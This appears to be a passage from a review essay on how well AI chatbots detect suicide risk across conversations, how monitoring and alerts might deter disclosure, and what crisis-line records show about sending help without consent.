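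False alarms also increased with context, from 7 to 13 replies out of 60, though this may be due to chance. The rates in the table imply a likelihood ratio of about 5.6 for the latest message alone and 3.9 for the other two formats. If these rates hold, extra context would catch more people at risk, but each flag would be weaker evidence of danger. The controls were deliberately difficult, so false alarms should be much rarer in conversations about neutral topics such as spreadsheets. Still, a better detection rate alone does not show that a system has become better at telling dangerous conversations from merely unhappy ones.

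Peart and colleagues tested subtler signs of risk. They wrote nine versions of an everyday conversation about a friend and a meal, covering depression, psychosis and domestic abuse at three levels of severity. Each version included five worrying remarks, which came either together in the last message or one at a time over the 21 messages. Everything else stayed the same, so they could isolate the effect of spreading the remarks out, which Liu and colleagues could not do. They ran more than 7,400 conversations with six models in June and July 2026. A separate model graded each final reply on a five-step scale, from ignoring the distress to putting the user's safety before the task. A reply passed if it reached at least the lower of the grades that two support workers expected.

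| Model | Passed with remarks in one message | Passed with remarks spread out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% |

The support workers hardly changed their expectations when the remarks were spread out, and only one of them expected a weaker response, in one scenario. Among the lowest-scoring models, GPT-5.5 made at least a gentle suggestion of support in 71% of the conversations with scattered remarks, but the support workers wanted more than a gentle suggestion in eight of the nine scenarios. Grok 4.3 did not acknowledge the distress at all in 57% of these conversations.

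Peart and colleagues suggest that the companies' instructions to their models may explain some of the difference. Anthropic asks Claude to protect users' interests and to share information they would want but have not asked for. Under OpenAI's published rules, assumed values such as kindness must never override the user's request. This explanation is plausible because every worrying remark accompanied a practical request, but the study did not test it.

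The grading may exaggerate the gap. It covered only the last reply, so a model that had suggested seeing a doctor ten messages earlier and did not repeat the suggestion could count as failing. The grader was also a Claude model, which might favour other Claude models, although it agreed closely with a researcher who scored 80 of the replies. The study included no conversations in which a few mild remarks did not indicate risk, so it cannot show whether the Claude models also interrupt people who are merely tired.

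In both studies, the models that missed the pattern had the whole conversation available. Companies could probably improve detection considerably by getting models to make better use of the conversation, without collecting or keeping any more data. Peart and colleagues propose testing a simple way to do this, in which the model summarises whatever the user has said about their wellbeing and consults the summary before each reply.

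### When longer context distracts the model

More text can also make a clear warning harder to notice. In *Conversational trajectory degrades large language model detection of suicidal ideation*, Kalinich, Luccarelli and colleagues (2026) took 400 statements that clinicians had checked, some expressing suicidal thoughts and some not. They inserted these statements at different points, up to 200 speaker turns in, in five psychotherapy transcripts and three synthetic ones. Then 49 language models and eight clinicians judged whether each statement expressed suicidal thoughts. Kalinich and colleagues registered their study plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results later.

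They scored accuracy with F1, which combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and has a maximum of 1:

F1 = 2 × (PPV × Se) / (PPV + Se)

The clinicians averaged 0.86 both at the start of a transcript and after 200 turns. Every family of models got worse as the conversation went on, which is a reason to test models on long conversations, but eight of the nine proprietary models still scored higher than the clinicians at 200 turns.

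Kalinich and colleagues then tested the 12 best models on transcripts of up to 1,500 turns. The content of a conversation affected accuracy more than its length did, and accuracy fell most with adversarial text. Repeating the instructions recovered a median of 89% of the lost accuracy in therapy transcripts, but only 38% in adversarial ones. This fix requires no additional information about the user.

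Each inserted statement was enough on its own to indicate risk, so the surrounding transcript could distract a model but could hardly help it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about gradual risk, which has to be recognised from a pattern across messages. For explicit statements, it suggests that a detector given fresh instructions and only a short stretch of conversation might work at least as well as one that rereads months of it, while exposing much less of what the user has said.

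A system that scores an F1 of 0.86 in the test could also raise mostly false alarms in real use. If half the test statements expressed suicidal thoughts, that score could correspond to a sensitivity and specificity of 86% each. At the 0.15% prevalence OpenAI estimates among ChatGPT's weekly users, fewer than one in a hundred flags would then be correct.

*SuiChat-CN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also measured how much context helps, using 13,312 excerpts from 20 public Chinese Telegram groups concerned with suicide. Models assigned each excerpt to one of six categories, based on either the whole excerpt, about 19 messages on average, or a single suspicious message. Across the 21 models with both scores listed, the surrounding messages raised F1 by a median of 3 points out of 100. GPT-5, for example, rose from 69.2 to 72.0. Three models did slightly or clearly worse with more context.

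Wang, Yu and colleagues call context essential, although the gain from including it was only three points. Context clearly matters in some cases. One user in their data wrote alarmingly about dying, and a friend's next message showed that the user had just lost a game. But their method probably understates the value of context, because they built each excerpt around a message containing a word associated with suicide. A person who never uses such a word, like the user rehoming their dog, would not have been in the data.

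### Linking separate conversations

Most controlled tests cover only one conversation. The main figures on linking several conversations come from OpenAI's May 2026 announcement of safety summaries, which are temporary notes on earlier signs of danger. OpenAI says it does not use the notes for general memory or personalisation. Psychiatrists and psychologists advised the company on when to create a note, how much earlier conversation to cover and how long ChatGPT should consider the note. Using the notes, ChatGPT may try to calm the situation, refuse to give dangerous details or suggest something safer. The announcement does not mention using them to send alerts.

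OpenAI measured how often ChatGPT gave the intended safe response in difficult test conversations where the risk became clear over time. In long single conversations, safe responses increased by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. Across several conversations, safe responses from GPT-5.5 Instant, then the default model, increased by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others.

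Only the 39% and 52% gains help justify keeping notes after a conversation ends. Within a single conversation, ChatGPT already had the earlier messages, so the gains presumably came mostly from training it to use them. Linking conversations helped more with harm to others, probably because someone planning violence may express anger in one chat and make a practical request in another, and neither may look alarming on its own.

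OpenAI gives no baselines, so the size of these gains is hard to judge. A 50% improvement could mean that safe responses rose from 20% to 30% of the total, leaving 70% unsafe, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10% unsafe. OpenAI also does not say how many conversations it tested or how much of the gain across conversations came from the notes rather than the additional training.

The effect on privacy is even less clear. OpenAI does not publish how long it keeps the notes, although its help page on data use states that it may keep copies of temporary chats for up to 30 days for safety. OpenAI also does not say in the announcement whether users can read, correct or delete notes about themselves. This matters because a few notes may contain serious errors, such as attributing a brother's threat to the user, even though the notes averaged 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy. Their higher score for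 relevance, 4.93, would not reflect such errors.

OpenAI also does not report a false-alarm rate, meaning how often the system writes a summary about someone who is in no danger. If it did so for 0.1% of 800 million weekly users, that would be about 800,000 people a week. OpenAI did check everyday chats, where responses stayed broadly comparable and users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without the summaries. This is reassuring about the quality of ordinary answers, but most people would not notice a mistaken summary that had not yet affected a reply.

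The independent tests only partly fit OpenAI's account. In the study by Liu and colleagues, ChatGPT coped well with ordinary conversations in which the user eventually became acutely suicidal. GPT-5.5 did badly with the scattered remarks that Peart and colleagues used, but none of those remarks stated a crisis. They also tested the model without ChatGPT's additional safeguards, through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. OpenAI designed its notes for rare, high-risk situations, so they might not have helped much anyway. Peart and colleagues suggest an optional mode as an alternative that would cover milder distress. Users would switch it on after learning that the system will store and reuse what they say about their wellbeing. This would be easier to justify under contextual integrity because users consent to it, but people who fear being reported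 are probably the least likely to turn it on.

### Recognising danger and responding to it

*DistressBench* (2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations written by clinicians and crisis counsellors. In 35.3% of the conversations where a model met every criterion for recognising the crisis, it still left out at least one action that the clinicians considered necessary, such as naming the right crisis service. Models scored lower on multi-turn conversations (68.5%) than on single messages (74.2%), but the benchmark's turn-by-turn measurements were not reliable enough to explain the gap.

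Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, found that the model they tested became more likely to acknowledge a risk of suicide as the user disclosed more, but less likely to point to a specific source of help as the conversation went on. Part of this decline may be reasonable, since repeating a crisis line's number in every reply would be irritating, but it is a problem if the user has become more desperate since they last saw the number.

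Successive models have become better at recognising risk, at least when the user expresses it. *Are artificial intelligence chatbots safe for suicide risk assessment?*, a review of mostly older systems, found that they judged very low and very high risk adequately but failed at intermediate levels. In *K-Bench* (2026), the leading models kept performing well as severity increased and other risks appeared alongside it. Giving models more time to reason did not improve their handling of risk on average. Models have had more difficulty recognising indirect signs. Peart and colleagues cite a simulation study by Wei and colleagues in which GPT-4o mini picked up culturally specific hints of suicide in 6% of its responses, GPT-4o in 8% and GPT-5 in 42%.

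In another test, the most common serious fault was failing to check whether the user was suicidal or in danger. The test used VERA-MH, an open-source benchmark from Spring Health, an American mental-health company, in which one model plays a user, another responds as the chatbot and a third grades the result. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, used it to produce 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and a preview of Gemini 3. The grading model judged that this failure created a high potential for harm in half of the conversations. It gave a similarly serious rating for sharing possible suicide methods in only two.

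Asking users directly about their state of mind, instead of inferring it from weeks of stored remarks, matters for privacy as well as safety because users can decide what to say. Some will lie or leave, but a question that follows a few scattered signs in one conversation would resolve many uncertain cases without a long-term record. A question also does far less harm than an alert if the suspicion is wrong, so under the rule for setting alert thresholds, a chatbot can ask on much weaker evidence.

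### How reliable the graders are

Tests of thousands of conversations rely on models to grade the replies, so Bentley and colleagues compared VERA-MH's automated grading with clinicians' ratings. Three clinicians from a group of six independently rated each conversation. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.77, and the main grading model's agreement with their majority view was 0.81.

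These results are good for such a difficult judgement, but large errors are still possible. The clinicians disagreed about a quarter of the time, and their most common disagreement was between the best rating and the worst. The four models that Bentley and colleagues tried as graders missed between 15% and 23% of the faults that most of the clinicians considered potentially very harmful. A chatbot could therefore score well on an automated test while still making mistakes that a clinician would notice.

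The six raters probably agreed more than clinicians in general would, because they all worked for Spring Health and trained together. The authors also work there and own shares in its parent company. Peart and colleagues cite a study by Jafari and colleagues in which three psychiatrists rated 360 chatbot replies and agreed poorly, because some put safety first while others gave more weight to keeping the person engaged or to cultural context. There may be no single correct response for a detector or chatbot to match, particularly in the middle range of risk, where deciding whether to alert someone is hardest.

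### What simulated users cannot show

Simulated users are only moderately convincing. Clinicians in the VERA-MH study rated them an average of 3.4 out of 5 for realism as people with mental-health problems and 2.9 for how they communicated, partly because they repeated themselves. The researchers had also told each simulated user how openly to disclose, but the clinicians' impression of that openness matched the instruction in only 36.5% of ratings. This seriously weakens a test of crisis detection, because people who hold back are the hardest to detect. Spring Health has since changed its simulation method to reduce the repetition.

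Scripted users have the opposite problem, because they say exactly what the researchers intended whatever the chatbot does. If a model asks the user in Peart and colleagues' conversation whether they are all right, the next message is still about dinner. The test cannot show whether a kind question would have led the person to say more, or whether an alarming one would have ended the conversation. Liu and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation.

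The tests also miss risk that builds slowly. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a viewpoint article, argues that some people deteriorate over days or weeks through lost sleep, withdrawal from others and a growing preoccupation with the chatbot, even when no single reply is unsafe. A conversation of 5 or 21 messages cannot reproduce that, and neither can inserting a statement deep in a therapy transcript. Records that follow the same people over a long period would be more informative, but they are also the most intrusive data to collect.

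Researchers cannot tell from these experiments what share of alerts would be justified in real use, because they deliberately fill their tests with crises, whereas a company has to find a few among a very large number of ordinary conversations. Simulated users also have no real outcomes, such as a suicide attempt or a recovery after a phone call, so the tests can measure whether a detector agrees with experts about what a conversation shows, but not whether detection prevents harm. Records of actual use, such as the 20,000 conversations in *Beyond Simulations* (2026), are better suited to estimating how often a detector is wrong in practice.

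The most important limitation for confidentiality is that simulated users disclose the same things whether or not the company might call the police, because they have no job or children to lose and no memory of a forced hospital admission. The detection rates in these studies therefore apply to real users only if people keep talking as they did before they knew about the monitoring.

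## Studies of whether people say less when others may be told

The ideal experiment would tell half of a chatbot's users, chosen at random, that the company may alert someone if they seem to be in danger, and compare how many in each half mention suicide. No published experiment appears to have done this. The closest experiments vary the promise of confidentiality that participants are given, and mostly measure how people feel or what they intend to do. Researchers have also asked people who hid suicidal thoughts why they did so, and have studied what happened when a new law or a news story made people less sure of their privacy.

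### Experiments with promises of confidentiality

In *Influence of physician confidentiality assurances on adolescents' willingness to disclose information*, Ford and colleagues (1997) played a recording of a doctor's appointment to 562 students at three suburban high schools in California. Depending on the group, the doctor promised unconditional confidentiality, promised confidentiality with exceptions, or did not mention confidentiality. The students then answered an anonymous questionnaire about how they would behave with that doctor.

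Among participants who heard no promise of confidentiality, 39% were willing to talk about sensitive matters (sexuality, drugs and mental health), compared with 46.5% in the two groups that heard one. Willingness to seek care in future was also higher with a promise, at 67% compared with 53%. The benefit was smaller when the doctor mentioned limits to confidentiality, as 62% would return to that doctor, compared with 72% for the doctor who promised it unconditionally.

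An AI counselling system that can send alerts can honestly promise confidentiality only with exceptions. In this trial, that conditional promise did no worse than saying nothing about confidentiality, and its advantage (62% against 53%) may be due to chance. A company that explains its exceptions might lose few users compared with one that says nothing, though it would lose some compared with one that falsely promises secrecy. The disclosure figure combines results for the conditional and unconditional promises, so it does not show whether hearing about exceptions made students say less. The students were also imagining a visit, and most were presumably not suicidal.

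*Confidentiality in health care* (1993) surveyed 1,295 Massachusetts high school students. Of these, 58% had health concerns they wanted to keep from their parents, and 25% said they would go without care in some situations if their parents might find out.

In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions*, Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel (2025) had 127 American participants talk to a chatbot on two days, once about hobbies and once about loneliness and lost relationships. For half of them, the chatbot introduced itself as a stranger who would not remember the conversation, and for the rest as a companion who would. People were more comfortable talking about loneliness with the stranger, rating their comfort at 5.98 on a seven-point scale, against 5.54 with the companion. The difference came from those who discussed loneliness on the first day. People who discussed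 hobbies first were about equally comfortable with either chatbot.

Greater comfort did not clearly lead people to say more. Replies about loneliness averaged 86 words to the stranger and 73 to the companion, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants in both groups rated themselves as almost completely honest, which left little room for a difference in those ratings. The researchers logged what people wrote to the "stranger" too, although they did not read it. Participants were responding to what the chatbot said about its memory, which they could not check.

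In *Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) asked 768 students in China to imagine a university chatbot. A statement about how the service protects data raised their intention to use it from 3.28 to 3.66 out of 5. A warning that the chatbot could not handle a crisis, and that people in severe distress should contact professionals, did not lower their intention, which was 3.48 with the warning alone and 4.00 with both messages. A service can therefore state its limits plainly without deterring people, but this warning left it to the student to contact someone. A notice that the university might contact someone itself could have a very different effect.

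### People who hid suicidal thoughts

The study most similar to a monitored chatbot used surveys on a phone. Knorr and Ammerman (2025), in *Suicide Risk Management in Ecological Momentary Assessment*, recruited people who had thought about killing themselves in the previous six months and sent them three short surveys a day for 30 days. Anyone who reported suicidal thoughts saw a reminder of crisis resources. If someone rated active suicidal thoughts at 3 or more out of 5, a researcher tried to phone them within 12 hours to assess the risk. Participants were told about these procedures and the limits of confidentiality before they agreed to take part.

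In all, 81 people later recalled having had suicidal thoughts while filling in a survey. Of these, 59% said they had hidden or understated the thoughts at least once, and 32% had done so repeatedly. Among those who had considered doing so, the most common reason was not wanting a call from the researchers (70% to 80%). About half feared a visit from emergency services to check on them, and about a third feared involuntary admission to hospital.

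The team made 78 checks on 33 people and never involved the police or sent anyone to hospital. The researchers had also explained that survey answers alone would not prompt a visit from emergency services. Much of the fear remained despite this accurate reassurance from a small, identifiable research team, so a line in a chatbot's terms of service is unlikely to remove it.

The study had no comparison group whose answers could not trigger a call, so the 59% does not measure how many people monitoring silences. Some participants would have hidden their thoughts anyway because of guilt or embarrassment, and one false answer in about 90 surveys was enough for a participant to be counted. Knorr and Ammerman cite an earlier study in which 22% understated their suicidal intent, commonly to stay below the level that would bring a researcher's call. Participants in that study kept completing surveys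 at the same rate after the researchers intervened, so a service that tracked only how many people stayed would have missed the understatement.

The calls themselves seem to have had modest effects. When someone's suicidal thoughts had been worse than usual, their next score on a scale from 4 to 20 was 0.27 points lower after a completed check than without one. People remembered more benefit than this, and 68% believed that the checks had reduced their suicidal thinking at least a little. The surveys were hours apart, so they would have missed relief that lasted only minutes. The calls were also triggered at a fairly low threshold, and might do more for someone in acute danger. If the small estimate is right, though, the harm from deterring many users would outweigh the benefit of similar checks.

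People in treatment have described the same fears. *Understanding Why Patients May Not Report Suicidal Ideation* (Richards et al., 2019) reports interviews with people who had attempted suicide within 60 days of reporting no suicidal thoughts on a questionnaire. Some had hidden their thoughts because they feared stigma, an overreaction or a loss of autonomy. Others said they had no such thoughts when they answered. Stronger confidentiality might have helped the first group to speak, but the second had nothing to disclose at the time.

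Blanchard and Farber (2020) studied 66 therapy clients who had concealed suicidal thoughts from their therapist. About 70% gave practical consequences outside therapy as a reason, mainly involuntary hospitalisation, which some expected even for mentioning mild suicidal thoughts. Nearly half said they would be more honest only if that threat were reduced or controlled. Everyone in the sample had concealed suicidal thoughts, so the study can't show how common concealment is. The results suggest that many clients expected a harsher response than most therapists would give.

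Uncertainty about the rules can keep people quiet. A student in *Exploring Barriers to Crisis Support*, a study of young adults, had started seeing a university counsellor but hesitated to be honest about suicidal thoughts. The student was living away from their home state and did not know its reporting laws. *Non-disclosing youth*, a study of young people who hide suicidal thoughts from their therapists, describes widespread confusion among professionals about when to break confidentiality and suggests that clearer explanations could relieve unrealistic fears. That is plausible, but the phone surveys show that explanation has limits.

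### What chatbot users say they would accept

In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), the study mentioned earlier, Tran, Lu and colleagues gave 300 American ChatGPT users 30 short scenarios each in which someone else received their conversations. Participants rated how appropriate each use was from 0 to 100. The scenarios varied at random in who received the text, why, what it was about, whether the user had agreed, and whether the company had removed identifying details.

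People disliked nearly all of the data collection they were asked about, giving it an average rating of 37.6. Even when a hospital received the conversations with the user's consent, anonymised and with personal details removed, the model's estimated rating was only about 41. Collecting the data without informing the user lowered the rating by about four points, and leaving in personal details lowered it by two. Changing the recipient from a hospital to a government agency or an insurer made no detectable difference, nor did changing the purpose to assessing mental health or fighting terrorism.

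Telling people that their data had been collected scored almost as well as asking them first, which is mildly encouraging for a service that gives honest notice. But none of the scenarios involved an emergency. Someone who objects to "assessing mental health", which could describe a research project, might still want an ambulance if they were dying. The finding that the recipient does not matter is especially hard to apply to a crisis, because a user may care a great deal whether the company calls their sister or the police.

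In *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 354 US adults who used chatbots for emotional support how various privacy controls would affect their willingness to talk. Several participants worried less about hackers than about a spouse, parent or friend who might pick up their phone. An alert to a family member would reach the people they were avoiding. Another participant said that being too honest about one's struggles "could lead to the police showing up at your house".

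The most popular controls let users delete a conversation or their whole account. Processing conversations only on the user's device would keep the text from the company altogether, but the odds of a higher rating for it were about a quarter of those for deletion. Many participants did not understand what it meant, and some expected a less capable chatbot. About one in six thought that no control offered meaningful protection. The preference for deletion can make crisis detection harder, because a user who deletes each difficult conversation also deletes the record a system would need to detect escalating risk.

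Some people choose chatbots because talking to one seems more private than talking to a person. In *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of how LGBTQ+ people use AI for advice on health and relationships, some participants praised the apparent anonymity and the freedom from ridicule. Others withheld their sexual orientation, gender identity or health information because they distrusted the companies. Such omissions are harder for a company to notice than a cancelled account, and they remove context that could help a system understand the danger.

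People turn to chatbots more often because of worries about other people than because they fear official consequences. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 49% of participants said their most important reason for turning to AI concerned other people, such as not wanting to burden them or be judged by them. Only 5.9% cited distrust or fear of the system. Promising never to call the police would therefore not address the more common worry, and messaging a user's worried mother would confirm it.

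### Duty-to-warn laws and surveillance revelations

Natural experiments use a real-world change in place of a researcher's manipulation. They can show what people do when the consequences are real, but it is harder to establish what caused any difference in behaviour.

In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards studied the US state laws that followed the *Tarasoff* case. States adopted duties to warn at different times and in different forms, so Edwards compared homicide rates within states before and after the change, controlling for lasting differences between states and for national trends. He estimated that mandatory duties to warn increased homicides by 5%. Fewer dangerous people may have received help because patients stopped mentioning violent thoughts or avoided treatment, or because therapists turned away people who seemed dangerous.

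This is the most alarming figure in the debate, but it is weak evidence. Edwards did not observe what anyone said in therapy, and inferred from deaths that patients had kept silent. American homicide rates also rose and fell sharply while states were adopting these laws, and by different amounts in different places, so differences caused by those swings can look like effects of the laws. Economists have since shown that models of this kind can mislead when places adopt a policy at different times and its effects change over time.

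The size of the estimate is also hard to believe. If people who were in therapy, or would have been without the law, commit one homicide in ten, the law would have to increase that group's killings by half to raise the total by 5%. If they commit one in twenty, the law would have to double the group's killings. A smaller effect in the same direction is easier to accept and would still matter to a company considering automatic reports of violent talk.

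Two other studies compared online behaviour before and after Edward Snowden revealed surveillance by the US National Security Agency in June 2013. Jonathon Penney (2016), in *Chilling Effects*, examined traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects. Views fell immediately after the revelations, and the longer-term trend also turned downwards. Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker, in *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, used Google data from eleven countries on searches for 282 terms that separate raters had scored for sensitivity. Searches fell for terms that people thought might get them into trouble with the US government. Outside the United States, they also fell for terms that were merely embarrassing or personal.

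Declining interest in terrorism could explain some of the fall on Wikipedia. It is less convincing for the search data, because Marthews and Tucker could compare sensitive terms with ordinary ones over the same months. The studies make it likely that some people avoid sensitive topics online when they learn that someone may be watching, even if they have done nothing wrong and are unlikely to face consequences. Neither study can show whether people in distress do the same.

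### Reasons people may keep talking

Despite the evidence for concealment, people still disclose a great deal. In Knorr and Ammerman's study, 92 of the 94 people who completed the follow-up survey had reported some suicidal thoughts on their phones, although they knew that an answer could lead to a call. Many participants evidently adjusted their answers rather than withholding everything. A few (7% of those who gave usable suggestions) said that knowing the team would check on them made them more comfortable about reporting.

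ChatGPT users in the study by Tran and colleagues also tended to disagree that their chats would stay private, but 27% used it for mental health support. Emotional conversations may themselves make people less cautious. In *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026), almost all interviewees said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathic, and most did nothing to protect their privacy. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, a review, cites a survey in which people were less concerned about privacy in emotional conversations with AI than in practical ones. Someone who mentions suicide may therefore no longer be thinking about a warning shown at the start of the chat. This would make the risk easier to detect, but the warning would then be weak evidence that the person had consented.

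Other users speak freely because they misunderstand the rules. *"It's a Fair Game", or Is It?*, a 2024 interview study by Zhiping Zhang and colleagues that Tran and colleagues cite, found that people weigh a chatbot's usefulness and convenience against the risk of disclosure, sometimes with mistaken ideas about what happens to their data. Wang and colleagues note earlier research in which users wrongly assumed that their conversations had the same protection as therapy. Even careful users could not learn the exact rules from the 27 public documents that Cheon and colleagues examined from six large US companies. None specified which facts would lead to a report to the authorities, or whether the company would tell the user afterwards.

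If people talk openly because they do not know about referrals, their present behaviour is an unreliable guide to what they will do once they know. They may become more guarded after a widely reported arrest. A policy could therefore suddenly lead people to say less years after it was introduced, including users of companies that never report anyone.

Some suicidal people want someone to know. Neisser (1993), in *Disclosing Adolescent Suicidal Impulses to Parents*, argues that therapists should be allowed to tell a suicidal adolescent's parents over the adolescent's objection if two other professionals agree and it would not be against the child's interests. Neisser treats most attempts as cries for help, and cites a study of 50 adolescent suicide attempts in which 86% of the young people told a potential helper afterwards. But the article also gives reasons to doubt that the helper should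 be a parent. In another study, 70% of attempts took place at home with the parents in the house, and only 20% of the young people told their parents first, if at all. When professionals at two high schools urged treatment for students they considered suicidal, half the parents refused.

Adults who use AI for support are similarly divided. Participants in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues rated crisis detection 4.16 out of 5 for importance, and openness about the limits of privacy slightly higher, at 4.34. They also ranked six possible replies to someone who says they are thinking about killing themselves. Immediately connecting the person to a human came first for 22% and last for 25%.

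Participants at higher risk of suicide had a weaker preference for being offered resources or a human. Varadarajan and colleagues compared how each participant ranked three replies that made such an offer and three that continued the conversation. Those with no suicidal thoughts in the past year ranked the offers higher by an average of 1.30 places. The average was 0.54 among people who had had such thoughts, and 0.07 among those with at least two signs of high risk. On average, this last group had almost no preference either way. A company that asked its general users whether they wanted alerts would overestimate support among those most likely to receive them.

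### How far the findings apply to chatbots

Each kind of evidence differs from a monitored chatbot in ways that could make the real effect larger or smaller.

| Evidence | Why chatbot users might hold back more | Why they might hold back less |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor's promise to adolescents | They may trust a company less than a doctor | They may feel anonymous, and nobody is in the room |
| Phone surveys with follow-up calls | The first contact might be a police officer instead of a researcher | The chatbot offers comfort in return, while a survey does not |
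| Concealment in therapy | They cannot ask software how it will respond, or negotiate | The company may not know where they are |
| Ratings of data sharing | An alert identifies them to someone who will act on it | The alert is meant to help them |
| Duty-to-warn laws | A company can screen every conversation, while a therapist judges only their own clients | Few users know the company's policy |
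| Surveillance revelations | Confiding suicidal thoughts reveals more than a web search | Surveillance offers no help, while an alert might |

Some people at risk will say less if they expect an unwanted call, a police visit or a hospital admission. The evidence comes from people who had suicidal thoughts as well as from imagined scenarios. Nobody has a credible estimate of what share of chatbot users would say less. That share probably depends on who is alerted, since someone who would welcome a text to a friend they had chosen might delete the app at the first mention of the police.

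Counting flags would not show a company whether users say less when others may be told. If flags fell by a fifth after it announced a new alert system, its users might be safer, or they might have learned which words to avoid. To tell the difference, the company would need to show the notice to randomly chosen users and later give both groups an anonymous survey that could not trigger an alert. The survey would ask whether they had thought about suicide and whether they had told the chatbot.

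## Records from crisis lines, social media and school monitoring

Long before people confided in chatbots, crisis lines had to decide what to do about callers who seemed likely to die and refused help. Social networks and schools later faced a similar choice about people who had not contacted a helpline. Records from all three describe real interventions and include accounts from people who went through them, which tests with simulated users cannot provide.

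### Three policies on sending help

The 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline is the US national crisis line, a network of more than 200 local centres that the nonprofit Vibrant Emotional Health administers with federal funding. Its policy requires counsellors to contact emergency services as a last resort, even without the caller's consent, if a caller at imminent risk will not or cannot make themselves safe, or if an attempt is already in progress.

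Trans Lifeline, a hotline for transgender people, promises in *Why to not call the police on trans people in crisis* that it will not call the police or 911 unless the caller explicitly asks, partly because American police often use force against people in crisis.

Samaritans, a helpline in the UK and Ireland, decides whether to break confidentiality mainly by considering whether the caller is able to make their own decisions. It may tell someone else about any child whose safety it is concerned about. It may do the same for an adult who, for example, does not understand the risks or loses consciousness during the call. An adult who understands the danger and refuses help would usually keep the right to refuse. Samaritans also needs to know who the person is before it can act, and it does not show callers' numbers to its volunteers. Samaritans NYC, a separate charity in New York, is stricter.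 Its *Privacy Policy* (2024) rules out any action without the caller's consent.

An AI company would find the Samaritans model hard to copy. A helpline that never sees its callers' phone numbers cannot be pressed to use them, but a chatbot company often knows who its users are. Judging whether someone can make decisions also differs from judging how suicidal they are, and most of the detectors in the controlled tests attempted only the second.

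### How often 988 sends help

In *What Happens When People are Actively Suicidal?*, a white paper for Vibrant, Drapeau (2024) added up reports from crisis centres for fiscal years 2020 to 2023, which include time before the line adopted the number 988. The national back-up centres had started reporting a few months earlier.

| | Centres reporting imminent-risk data | National back-up centres |
|---|---|---|
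| Calls answered | 1,968,317 | 1,155,584 |
| Calls at imminent risk | 66,209 | 37,924 |
| Help sent with consent | 16,779 | 10,125 |
| Help sent without consent | 16,402 | 7,281 |
| Help sent, but person not found | 5,578 | 2,051 |
| Share of all calls in which help was sent | 2.0% | 1.7% |

Across both groups, about 0.8% of calls, or one in 130, led to help that the caller had not agreed to. Among callers at imminent risk, the share was 23%. Vibrant's usual statement that fewer than 2% of calls involve emergency services is therefore roughly right, but it would mislead someone who is close to a suicide attempt and wants to know what will happen if they call. The figures are somewhat uncertain because centres reported emergency dispatches separately from imminent-risk calls and did not all keep records the same way.

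In *The Problem with 988*, which Trans Lifeline helped fund, Leigh, Latty and colleagues (2024) call Vibrant's 2% figure a significant underestimate. They cite 2022 data from 21 states, in which crisis lines sent the police in an average of 3.6% of calls, and in 17.3% in the highest state. This is weak evidence against Vibrant's figure because the data include lines outside the 988 network, the average weights all states equally regardless of size, and the median state's rate was 2.0%.

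Leigh and colleagues also calculate that a 2% rate would mean more than 200,000 emergency interventions in 988's first two years, when it received over 10 million calls, texts and chats. Those interventions include ones for people who wanted an ambulance. At the rate in Drapeau's data, about 76,000 would have been without consent, if texts and chats led to such interventions as often as calls did. Leigh and colleagues' complaint about secrecy is more convincing. They first asked the federal agency that oversees 988 for records in July 2022, and its reply two years later contained nothing about emergency interventions.

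A caller's chance of an unwanted visit also seems to depend on which centre answers. Drapeau cites a review of 42,242 calls from 2007, in which one centre sent emergency services in 0.5% of calls and another in 8.5%. The review took this gap as a sign that centres differed substantially in how they defined imminent risk or responded to it, though some may have had more callers in danger. AI companies that choose their own thresholds could easily differ as much.

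The policy of sending help without consent was a response to cases in which counsellors had failed to send help. Drapeau describes a study by Mishara and colleagues, who monitored calls to crisis centres in 2003 and 2004 and heard 33 suicide attempts in progress. Counsellors sent emergency services to six of these callers, and eight callers changed their minds. In ten cases the counsellor began no rescue. The national network wrote its guidelines on imminent risk because of such findings.

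### What happened to the callers

Counsellors can often reduce the risk enough through conversation alone. In Gould and colleagues' 2012 study of 491 imminent-risk calls, which Drapeau also describes, counsellors judged in 192 cases (39%) that the risk had fallen far enough to make a rescue unnecessary. They sent help without the caller's cooperation in 24.6% of calls and with it in 19.1%. Among callers with an attempt under way, 30.3% agreed to accept emergency services. A counsellor who calls 911 immediately would lose the chance to get that agreement, as would a chatbot that ends the conversation when it detects danger.

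Research on how callers fare is encouraging but limited. The scoping review *Low-threshold secondary and tertiary suicide prevention measures for individuals with suicid-related thoughts* found that all nine of its studies of telephone lines reported less suicidal distress after a call. These studies covered both Samaritans and the US national line, so callers seem to benefit from talking under either policy. But the studies measured distress in different ways, and their results do not isolate the effect of sending help.

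Some measures of success are also generous. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 84% of 646 calls to the US crisis line for veterans had a favourable outcome. An outcome counted as favourable if the counsellor resolved the call or referred the caller to a local health provider, whether or not the referral helped. The review rated the study at high risk of bias.

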